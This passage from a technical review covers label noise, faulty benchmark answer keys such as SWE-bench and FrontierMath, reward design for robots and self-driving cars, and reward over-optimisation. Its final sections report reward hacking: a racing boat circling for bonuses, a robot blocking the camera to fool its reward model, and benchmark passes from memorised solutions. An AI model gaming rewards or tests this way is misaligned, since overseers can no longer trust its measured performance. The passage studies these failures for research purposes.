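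Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, extend the theory to errors that depend on the image. They measure how much of the original signal survives at each point, which for two classes is

$$\text{relative signal strength} = \frac{\tilde{p}-0.5}{p-0.5}$$

or zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of 0.5. For a patch that certainly contains a person, random omissions of 2% leave a strength of 0.96. If annotators omit 40% of partly hidden people, the strength for such a patch is 0.2. In the paper's bounds, the error due to limited data grows in proportion to one over this strength and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Keeping the same guarantee at a strength of 0.2 therefore takes 25 times as many examples as at a strength of 1.

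More data does not help where the strength is zero. A partly hidden shape with *p* = 0.8 and a learned probability of 0.48 is in this region. Collecting more images with the same labelling habits only raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method that uses only the noisy labels can avoid this loss. If the region covers a share *ε* of the inputs in a two-class problem, the worst-case error exceeds the best possible error by at least *ε*/2.

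Their theory also gives a reason not to worry too much about random errors, because it shows that training as if the labels were correct is close to the best any method can do without extra information. The researchers tried this on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs labelled by people. They trained a simple classifier on image features that a network had learned without labels, and achieved the best result on the benchmark at the time.

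Recent tests use more realistic errors. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) reports that errors between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, are harder to handle than uniformly random ones because the wrong labels are plausible. Part of the difference is that errors concentrated in one similar class leave the correct class with a smaller lead. If 40% of labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the correct class has 60% of the labels and each wrong class has about 4%. If all the errors go to one similar class, the correct class leads by only 60% to 40%.

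Even this scheme gives every cat the same chance of being mistaken for a dog, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out. To get closer to real errors in medicine, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to give each image its own chance of a wrong label.

A method that copes well with random label errors may not cope with errors concentrated on ambiguous cases. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tested a new classifier on six sets of medical images. With 30% or more of the labels wrong at random, it was more accurate than three other methods on all six. When the errors were concentrated on ambiguous images, the paper did not claim that the classifier was better than its rivals. The two comparisons used different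 rival methods, so the type of error may not explain the difference in results. The errors on ambiguous images were also artificial, because a second network estimated which images were ambiguous, and radiologists may find different images difficult.

Direct measurements of how real annotation errors affect trained driving or medical systems are scarcer than these simulations. Saeeda and colleagues say the effect on automated vehicles is not understood well enough. In medicine, the care-management algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness is a clear case of measured harm from systematically wrong labels.

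### Measured error and true error

Wrong test labels distort the measured performance of a model even if its training was perfect. Let *e* be the share of test cases that the model gets wrong and *q* the share with wrong labels, again with two classes. The test counts a mistake whenever the model's answer differs from the label. This happens if the model is wrong and the label right, or if the model is right and the label wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error is

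$$m = e\,(1-q) + q\,(1-e)$$

For a true error of 1% and a label error of 3%, this gives 0.97% + 2.97%, or 3.94%. About three quarters of the apparent mistakes are label errors. Even a perfect model would have a measured error of 3%, which makes strict requirements hard to verify. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a developer can hardly show that a detector meets a limit of 0.1% false detections, like SMIRK's.

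Independent errors at least make a model look worse than it is. Shared errors do the opposite, because the model and the label agree when both are wrong. If *c* is the share of cases where this happens, the measured error is

$$m = e + q - 2c$$

Suppose model A makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the labels, while model B has learned to repeat the labels' mistakes exactly:

| | True error | Label error | Both wrong | Measured error |
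|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 0.03% | 3.94% |
| Model B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

A developer who goes by the test would release model B, which is wrong three times as often. The formula also shows why a score better than the accuracy of the labels is a reason for suspicion. The measured error can fall below the label error only if *c* is more than half of *e*, which means that more than half of the model's mistakes coincide with mistakes in the labels.

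Label errors of a realistic size can change which driving model appears best. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured errors in the three-dimensional boxes around objects in a limited number of driving sequences. The researchers then treated the validation labels of Argoverse 2, a public driving data set, as correct and added random errors of the measured size to them. The scores of VoxelNeXt, a published detector, fell by more than its lead on the benchmark.

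The detector stayed the same throughout, so the drop in measured performance came from the errors in the test labels. The paper suggests that errors in training labels may reduce real performance by a similar amount, but the experiment does not show this. Adding errors at random may also understate the problem, since random errors are less likely to match a detector's mistakes.

### Errors in published answer keys

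Published test sets can contain label errors, though developers often treat them as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets for images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag labels that looked wrong. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels failed this review. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

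The models did not flag every error. The first estimate of the error rate in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, was 6%. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the models had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. However, more than half of the problems in this sample were images that showed two of ImageNet's classes, so the label was incomplete but not false.

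Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 existing models on ImageNet. Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking, which suggests that a small share of errors has little effect on comparisons of average accuracy. But on only the images with a wrong label and a clear correction, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

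Part of this reversal is automatic, since a model that matches the wrong label on such an image cannot match the right one. More importantly, the larger models matched the wrong labels more often. In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, larger networks were less affected by random errors. Larger models may therefore be better at withstanding random errors but also more likely to reproduce systematic ones. The cause is unsettled. The models could have picked up the pattern from similar errors in the training labels or through developers' repeated tuning against the same test.

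More recent audits have found higher error rates in tests of AI systems' programming and mathematical skills. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report and the software's code and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which serve as the ground truth. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description had not mentioned, and the rest of the flawed problems had other faults.

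The 59.4% figure corresponds to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have faulty tests. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are one reason a model fails a problem.

The audit also found that some of the problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning described this parameter from a later release of the software. In such a case, a pass reflects exposure to the published solution as well as programming skill.

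OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of all tasks, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* mentions an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

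By the time of the audit, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required. A pass rate on such a benchmark can therefore be too high or too low. OpenAI uses these results in decisions about safety and release, where underestimating a dangerous capability could lead to harm.

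Expert authorship does not prevent such errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a new version in June, after human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

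A wrong answer key in mathematics mostly lowers scores, because a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. This is consistent with *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, which reports that scores rose after the benchmark was corrected while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

| Test set | How reviewers chose items | Share found faulty |
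|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images | Models flagged 5,440; experts later sampled the rest | 6% at first, then nearly 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of the 138, at least 16% of the set |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | An automatic filter flagged 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% of the set |
| FrontierMath, 350 problems | AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then human review | 42% of the set |

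How reviewers choose items also affects which kinds of error they find. If they audit only the problems a model failed, they will find tests that reject correct answers but may miss tests that accept wrong ones, because the model is more likely to have passed those problems.

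## How reward functions are built and what they leave out

A reward function turns each moment of an agent's behaviour into a number. If its designers leave something out, training doesn't account for it unless it affects something they included. A delivery robot whose reward covers only speed and arrival gets the same score whether or not it frightens the people it passes.

Rewards come from five main sources, which tend to omit different things.

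| Source | What goes in | What comes out | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Measured quantities, such as speed and distance | A number at every step | Anything without a sensor or a term |
| Success check | Images and sensor readings from an attempt | Success or failure | How the robot achieved the result |
| Model fitted to comparisons | Pairs of recordings and people's choice of the better one | A score for any recording | How much worse one outcome is than another |
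| Inference from demonstrations | Recordings of a skilled person | A reward that would explain the person's behaviour | The severity of events the person always avoided |
| Large pretrained model | A task description and recordings | A reward program or a score | Faults the model does not recognise |

The sources overlap, since a pretrained model can also write a formula or a success check.

### Formulas on measured quantities

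A formula scores several measured quantities, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk forwards. Their reward for this one behaviour has 19 terms:

| Group | Terms, with their weights |
|---|---|
| Task | Forward speed (1, rising to 3), straight line (1.5, rising to 3) |
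| Gait | Timing of foot contacts (1), stride length (1), leg symmetry (3), foot clearance error (−2), foot slip (−1), landing force (−0.001) |
| Posture and stability | Arm posture error (−1), leg posture error (−0.7), sideways and vertical motion (−0.5), tilting rate (−1), upright body (1.8), body height (1) |
| Smoothness and effort | Staying alive (0.05), size of commands (−0.1), change in commands (−0.15), joint acceleration (−0.000001), joint limits (−0.5) |

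Every weight sets a rate of exchange. The height term is largest when the base of the robot's body is 0.793 metres above the ground:

$$r_{\text{height}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(z-0.793)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right)$$

At a height *z* of 0.793 metres the term is 1, and at 0.67 metres it is about 0.05. Stooping that far lowers the reward by about 0.95 per step, while the speed term can add up to 3 once its weight has risen. If stooping raised the speed term from 1 to 2, the stooping policy would earn slightly more reward, other things being equal. But 0.67 metres is the lowest height the researchers consider safe, so they enforce this limit through a separate safety cost.

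None of the 19 terms refers to people or objects near the robot. This is reasonable for learning to walk on an empty floor, but a robot using the same policy in a warehouse would need something else to keep it away from people.

Driving rewards include terms for other road users. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms that researchers use in the CARLA driving simulator, including the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the predicted time to a collision and a small bonus for every time step without a collision. The bonus gives a slow trip a higher reward than a fast one unless another term offsets it.

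### The price of a violation

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* demonstrates an assurance method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones, where radiation or magnetism could damage the goods. It has 250 units of energy and uses one per unit of time. One safety requirement limits it to 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

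An example with invented numbers shows how a reward handles this requirement. Reaching the goal adds 100, each time step subtracts 1, and each step in a zone subtracts a further *c*. The direct route takes 60 steps, 25 of them in a zone. A detour takes 100 steps and avoids the zones. Both routes are well within the energy limit.

| | Score | *c* = 1 | *c* = 1.6 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 100 − 60 − 25*c* | 15 | 0 | −10 |
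| Detour | 100 − 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *c* = 1, training favours the direct route, although it breaks the requirement. The preference flips when *c* exceeds 1.6.

An engineer who looks only at this map might choose *c* = 1.7. On another map, the direct route may also take 60 steps but spend only 21 of them in a zone, which is still over the limit. That route scores 4.3 and beats the detour. With *c* = 3 it scores below the detour, but so does a 60-step route with 15 steps in a zone, which the requirement allows. The allowed route scores −5, so the vehicle takes the detour and loses 40 steps for no safety reason. A fixed penalty per step cannot express a limit, because it penalizes the twenty-first step in a zone the same as the first.

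The engineer could instead apply no penalty for the first 20 steps and subtract 50 when the total passes 20. The direct route on the first map then scores −10, and the permitted shortcut still scores 40. This works reliably only if the state records the accumulated time.

The published vehicle chooses its actions from 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. Suppose it reaches the edge of a zone that takes 10 steps to cross. If it has already spent 5 steps in zones, it may go ahead, but if it has spent 15, it has to go round. The 48 readings are the same in both cases, so the policy makes the same choice. More training does not help, because the readings don't include the time already spent in zones, which determines when the penalty applies. Engineers can solve the problem by adding that time as a forty-ninth input. The readings also leave out the remaining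 energy, so the vehicle can't choose a shorter route when it is running low.

Tests that report only averages can hide such violations. In the paper's general verification tests, the vehicle spent an average of 15.5 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. The average would be the same if the vehicle spent 40 steps there in 30% of missions and 5 steps in the rest. When the verification team started the vehicle close to the obstacle, the average rose to 23.5, and the paper concludes that the vehicle does not meet the requirement in this situation.

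The paper's own reward increases as the vehicle gets closer to the goal, with penalties of 0.1 per step in a zone and 10 for a collision. As printed, the formula subtracts these penalties as negative numbers, which would add to the reward. This is probably a misprint, since the text calls them penalties, but the same error in a training program would reward the vehicle for being in a zone or colliding.

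### Keeping safety costs apart from the reward

In a constrained Markov decision process, engineers do not have to put a price on violations. They define a separate cost *k<sub>t</sub>* for each step and a limit *d*, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} k_t\right] \le d$$

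For the delivery vehicle, *k<sub>t</sub>* is 1 in a zone and 0 elsewhere, and *d* is 20. Some algorithms adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below it, so nobody has to find the value of 1.6 by hand.

However, the constraint limits only the average across missions, while the requirement applies to every mission. Without discounting, a policy that takes the direct route on 80% of missions and the detour on the rest spends an average of 0.8 × 25 = 20 steps in zones. This satisfies the constraint and earns an average reward of 32, compared with 0 for always taking the detour. If these are the only two routes, this is the best policy the constraint allows, but it violates the requirement on 80% of missions.

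Mestres and colleagues therefore extend their training method to limits on the probability of a violation. The state must stay within a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, the delivery vehicle could exceed its time limit in at most one mission in 20, again provided that its state includes the accumulated time.

They also show how to enforce such a limit with an ordinary cost function. The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 also keeps the chance below 5%. But a policy that fails in 1% of episodes, with 100 unsafe steps each time, has an expected number of 1 and would be rejected even though it meets the 5% limit. The researchers used a version of this stricter cost in their experiments because training directly on the probability tended to stall.

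Their results give some support to keeping the cost separate. When the robot learned to squat, ordinary training with a correctly weighted safety penalty performed about as well as their constrained method. But the right weight was "very task-dependent", and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. For a drone that had to avoid obstacles, larger penalties made ordinary training unstable, though the researchers say more careful tuning might have helped.

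Someone still has to define the cost and measure it. The delivery vehicle's measured cost leaves out time spent in a zone that its sensors do not detect. The walking robot's safety cost covers its balance and the height and tilt of its body, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still make the robot walk towards a person.

### Reward shaping

If the delivery vehicle earned a reward only on arrival, an untrained policy would hardly ever receive one. Designers therefore often add rewards for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. The added rewards can change which policy is best. If designers reward every metre gained but subtract nothing for a metre lost, the vehicle can collect reward indefinitely by driving back and forth.

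Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this problem. Designers give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add the following amount to the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′*:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out a short proof. Over *T* steps, each potential in the discounted sum appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except for the first and last:

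$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F_t = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a task that never ends, with *γ* below 1 and a bounded potential, the term with *s<sub>T</sub>* shrinks to zero. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy gets the same bonus and the best policy stays the best. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is essentially the only form of added reward per transition that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

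That paper also shows that an agent going round in a circle can earn shaping reward, contrary to a common explanation. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and *γ* = 0.99, a vehicle parked 10 metres from the goal earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 at every step. This gives it no advantage for standing still, because the discounted total over unlimited time is 10, exactly what a vehicle that drives to the goal receives from shaping.

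Shaping needs more care when missions end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the theorem covers tasks with no end or with an absorbing state, a final state that the agent never leaves. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 metres from the goal and rewards are not discounted. A successful mission earns a bonus of 10, a collision one metre from the goal earns 9, and a collision at the start earns nothing. The shaping therefore adds a reward for crashing later. Designers can remove this reward by setting the potential of every final state to zero, which gives all three missions a bonus of 10.

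Shaping of this kind also preserves any fault in the original reward. In the example with *c* = 1, the direct route still scores 15 more than the detour.

### The crash risk that a reward accepts

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying in the middle of the lane or penalising lane changes. A lane-change penalty also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. Of the ten papers examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

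The reviewers also devised a way to calculate how much crash risk a reward accepts. It compares three trips: the car arrives safely, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. If *G* is the total reward of a trip, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the chance *p* of arriving safely satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{safe}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

which gives

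$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Driving scores better than staying parked if the chance of arriving safely is above *p*, the indifference point. At that point, the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) safe trips per crash. The crash happens halfway along the route, so the distance per crash is (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a more recent reward function, which gives +25 for success, −10 for a collision with a vehicle and −15 for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The calculation below assumes that a parked car receives zero reward and leaves out the paper's smaller rewards for speed and progress.

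| Collision with | Chance of arriving safely at indifference | Accepted chance of a crash per trip | Distance per crash on a 1 km route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle | 10/35 = 28.6% | 71.4% | 0.9 km |
| A pedestrian or cyclist | 15/40 = 37.5% | 62.5% | 1.1 km |

A policy that hit a pedestrian on 60% of its trips would score higher than a parked car. Adding the rewards for speed and progress would widen the gap, because a car earns them before it crashes. These figures describe only the reward; the paper is about safe reinforcement learning, and its training may limit risk in other ways. The penalty would have to be about 2.5 million for a parked car to outscore every policy that crashes more than once per 100,000 kilometres, assuming a 1-kilometre route with success still worth 25.

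The reviewers could apply this test to nine reward functions. Seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the reviewers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The review is from 2021 and covers research papers. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

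One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it could teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. This seems reasonable, but someone has to decide the true value, and the design process they found makes that unlikely. All eight teams that described their process had trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until satisfied. Trial and error probably catches blatant faults, but it can also fit the reward to one algorithm and one set of test conditions, with unknown effects elsewhere.

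Researchers have continued to criticise driving rewards since then. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that previous studies oversimplified safety and proposes a risk term for the reward that draws on published safety models for automated vehicles.

### Checks of success

For many robot tasks, people can easily recognise success but would struggle to write it as a formula using joint angles. A success check takes images and sensor readings from an attempt and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

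In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, which are large language models that write and run programs, to produce such checks. The agents received a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and searched for a program that distinguished the two accurately and quickly. Their check for inserting a pin into a 4-millimetre hole combines visual alignment, the height of the robot's hand and estimates of force. Their check for threading a zip tie uses two cameras to avoid false positives, because a strap lying beside the head of the tie can appear from one side to pass through it.

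False positives matter most early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the check accepts every success but also 2% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts, the check accepts 100 successes and 198 failures, so about two thirds of the rewards go to failed attempts.

A check can also test the wrong thing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that may make all the right movements to wash a cup but leave it dirty, so cleanliness needs its own criterion that sensors can observe. Even a correct result does not show that the robot achieved it safely. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by setting hard limits, outside the reward program, on the robot's movements and counting any attempt that violates them as a failure. An attempt that inserts a pin but scratches the part beside it would still count as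 a success if the robot stayed within those limits.

### Models fitted to people's comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two recordings is better than to score either one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a reward model. If *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) are the scores of two recordings, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

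The model gives two recordings with equal scores a 50% probability each of being chosen, rising to 73% for a recording that scores 1 point higher than the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The fitted model can then score recordings that nobody has compared.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The comparisons alone therefore do not show where acceptable behaviour ends.

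The size of a fitted difference reflects how consistently people choose, not how much worse one outcome is. If 99% of people prefer a careful delivery to one that scratches a box, and 99% prefer it to one that injures a bystander, both differences are the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. Direct comparisons between the scratch and the injury would separate them, but if 99% of people consider the injury worse, the model puts it only another 4.6 below the scratch, so the injury counts as about twice as bad. To learn how much risk of injury people would accept, designers would have to ask them about risks, for instance whether they prefer ten scratched boxes or a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury. Most people find such questions harder to answer.

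### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of a skilled person to look for a reward under which that person's behaviour would be the best choice. It can capture preferences that nobody has managed to write down, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the best policies unchanged, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

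The problem is worse for rare, severe events. Suppose an expert drives the delivery vehicle and always takes the detour. With the other invented rewards fixed, this shows only that the expert's *c* is at least 1.6. A *c* of 2 and a *c* of 2,000 fit the recording equally well but would lead to very different choices if the detour were longer.

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) demonstrated this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. From 10,000 recorded runs by a computer expert, a standard method inferred a penalty for falling off the cliff but greatly underestimated its size. The researchers then let the expert choose how carefully to move. At care level *n*, a move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and the penalty for making the move rises steadily with *n*.

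The level of care an expert chooses indicates how large the penalty is. For simplicity, suppose that every slip leads to a fall. Raising the level from 8 to 9 then reduces the chance of a fall by 1/512, and raising it from 9 to 10 reduces it by another 1/1,024. An expert who chooses level 9 must therefore consider a fall between 512 and 1,024 times as bad as having to take one extra level of care.

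With this information, the researchers recovered the severity of the fall from 100 runs by a computer-controlled expert. They also recovered it from 10 runs by one of the two researchers, though the estimated rewards varied considerably. In the human runs, the player held down a key to show care. On a road or a factory floor, the method would have to infer care from signs such as low speed, which can have other causes.

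### Why robot reward models need examples of failure

Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes. Researchers usually record demonstrations for robots to imitate, so they filter out failed attempts. They also can't safely stage many dangerous failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models therefore overrate bad behaviour, and that roboticists need to collect and release far more recordings of failure.

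They tested three reward models that judge a robot's behaviour from video. ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and from altered copies that serve as examples of failure. It learns to give each frame of a successful recording a reward equal to the share of the video that has elapsed, so the reward is essentially a measure of progress. GVL uses a large pretrained model, in this case GPT-5, to judge the frames. Dopamine is a pretrained model that its developers trained further on labels of task progress.

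The test recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which people evaluate robots on real tasks at several sites. For tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, the reward models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human evaluators 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

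These figures include disagreements in both directions, so they alone do not show that the models' rewards are too high. The evidence for that comes mainly from individual recordings. In one, the robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but the rewards from all three models kept rising.

The researchers then gave GVL examples of failure without retraining it. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. On the hardest tasks, the videos helped only when they came with a reward for every time step, to show where the behaviour went wrong. With these rewards, accuracy improved by about 10%.

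The experiment supports the argument, but it covers only one reward model. The examples of failure also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. GVL produced the step-by-step reward labels itself, and the researchers used people's preferences to choose among its answers, so the labels do not independently measure when each failure occurred.

Tian and colleagues consider several objections. The test results suggest that seeing accidents in internet videos does not teach large pretrained models enough to recognise subtle failures by robots. Human evaluators managed to judge the attempts without measurements of force or touch, which cameras cannot provide. One could estimate a reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting failures, but nobody can measure how often a model accepts failures if the data contain none. Formal rules that a program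 can check would avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to write for every situation in an ordinary home. The researchers expect such rules to complement learned rewards.

The success checks in *ENPIRE* also relied on recorded failures, which were easy to collect because a badly inserted pin does little harm. Developers of driving systems cannot collect collisions with people this way, so they have to construct negative examples or find them in records of accidents and near misses. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026), for instance, pairs a high-risk path with a safer alternative and rewards a planned path for being close to the safer one and far from the risky one. This part of the reward measures distance from only one danger, so a planned path can score well on it and still lead towards another.

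## What optimisation does to an imperfect reward

A reward can rank ordinary behaviour well and still fail when engineers train a policy to maximise it. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that the reward overrates. The more behaviours an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that the reward greatly overrates. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

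### Choosing the best of many candidates

In the simplest case, a developer scores 1,000 candidate policies and keeps the one with the highest reward. The policies' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each policy's reward equals its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the reward has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. On average, the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected reward is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True value and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this on average. The winner's true value therefore averages about 2.3, while the highest true value in the group averages about 3.2.

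Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true value *X* and the error *Z* are independent and normal with mean zero, a candidate with reward *r* has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Halving the standard deviation of the error raises the share of true value from 50% to 80%, and doubling it lowers the share to 20%.

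A reward with as much error as the one in the example would seem acceptable in an ordinary test. It ranks two random candidates correctly 75% of the time, about as often as the robot reward models that Tian and colleagues tested agreed with people on picking and placing objects. Developers also use such models after training to choose among candidates, as in the example. The robot's policy proposes several actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

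If errors are normally distributed, a wider search still helps, because the winner's true value keeps rising with the number of candidates. The danger is that a developer mistakes the winner's score of 4.6 for its true value. The outcome is worse if errors are rare but large. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of its true value.

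| Candidates | Winner's reward, normal errors | True value | Winner's reward, with the fault | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

If a fault in the reward inflates the score of one candidate in 1,000 on average, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one that triggers it, and that candidate nearly always wins. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten trigger the fault and the winner is the best of those ten, so the developer might as well have searched only ten. If the fault rewarded harmful behaviour, the winner could be worse than a candidate picked at random. A test on 100 ordinary candidates would miss the fault 90% of the time.

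A policy can also change what is measured. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which caused the reward model to reward it wrongly. Similarly, if the penalty for the delivery vehicle in the earlier examples depends on the unsafe zones its sensors detect, the vehicle could get more reward by entering a zone at an angle where they detect nothing. In such cases the policy's actions create the error, so the error rate in recordings of other policies is of little use for estimating it.

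### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as a policy is optimised harder against a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers from a language model. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one. The true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing.

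They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the new policy makes the same choices as the original and grows as the two differ. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the true scores for picking the best answer and for reinforcement learning followed

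$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

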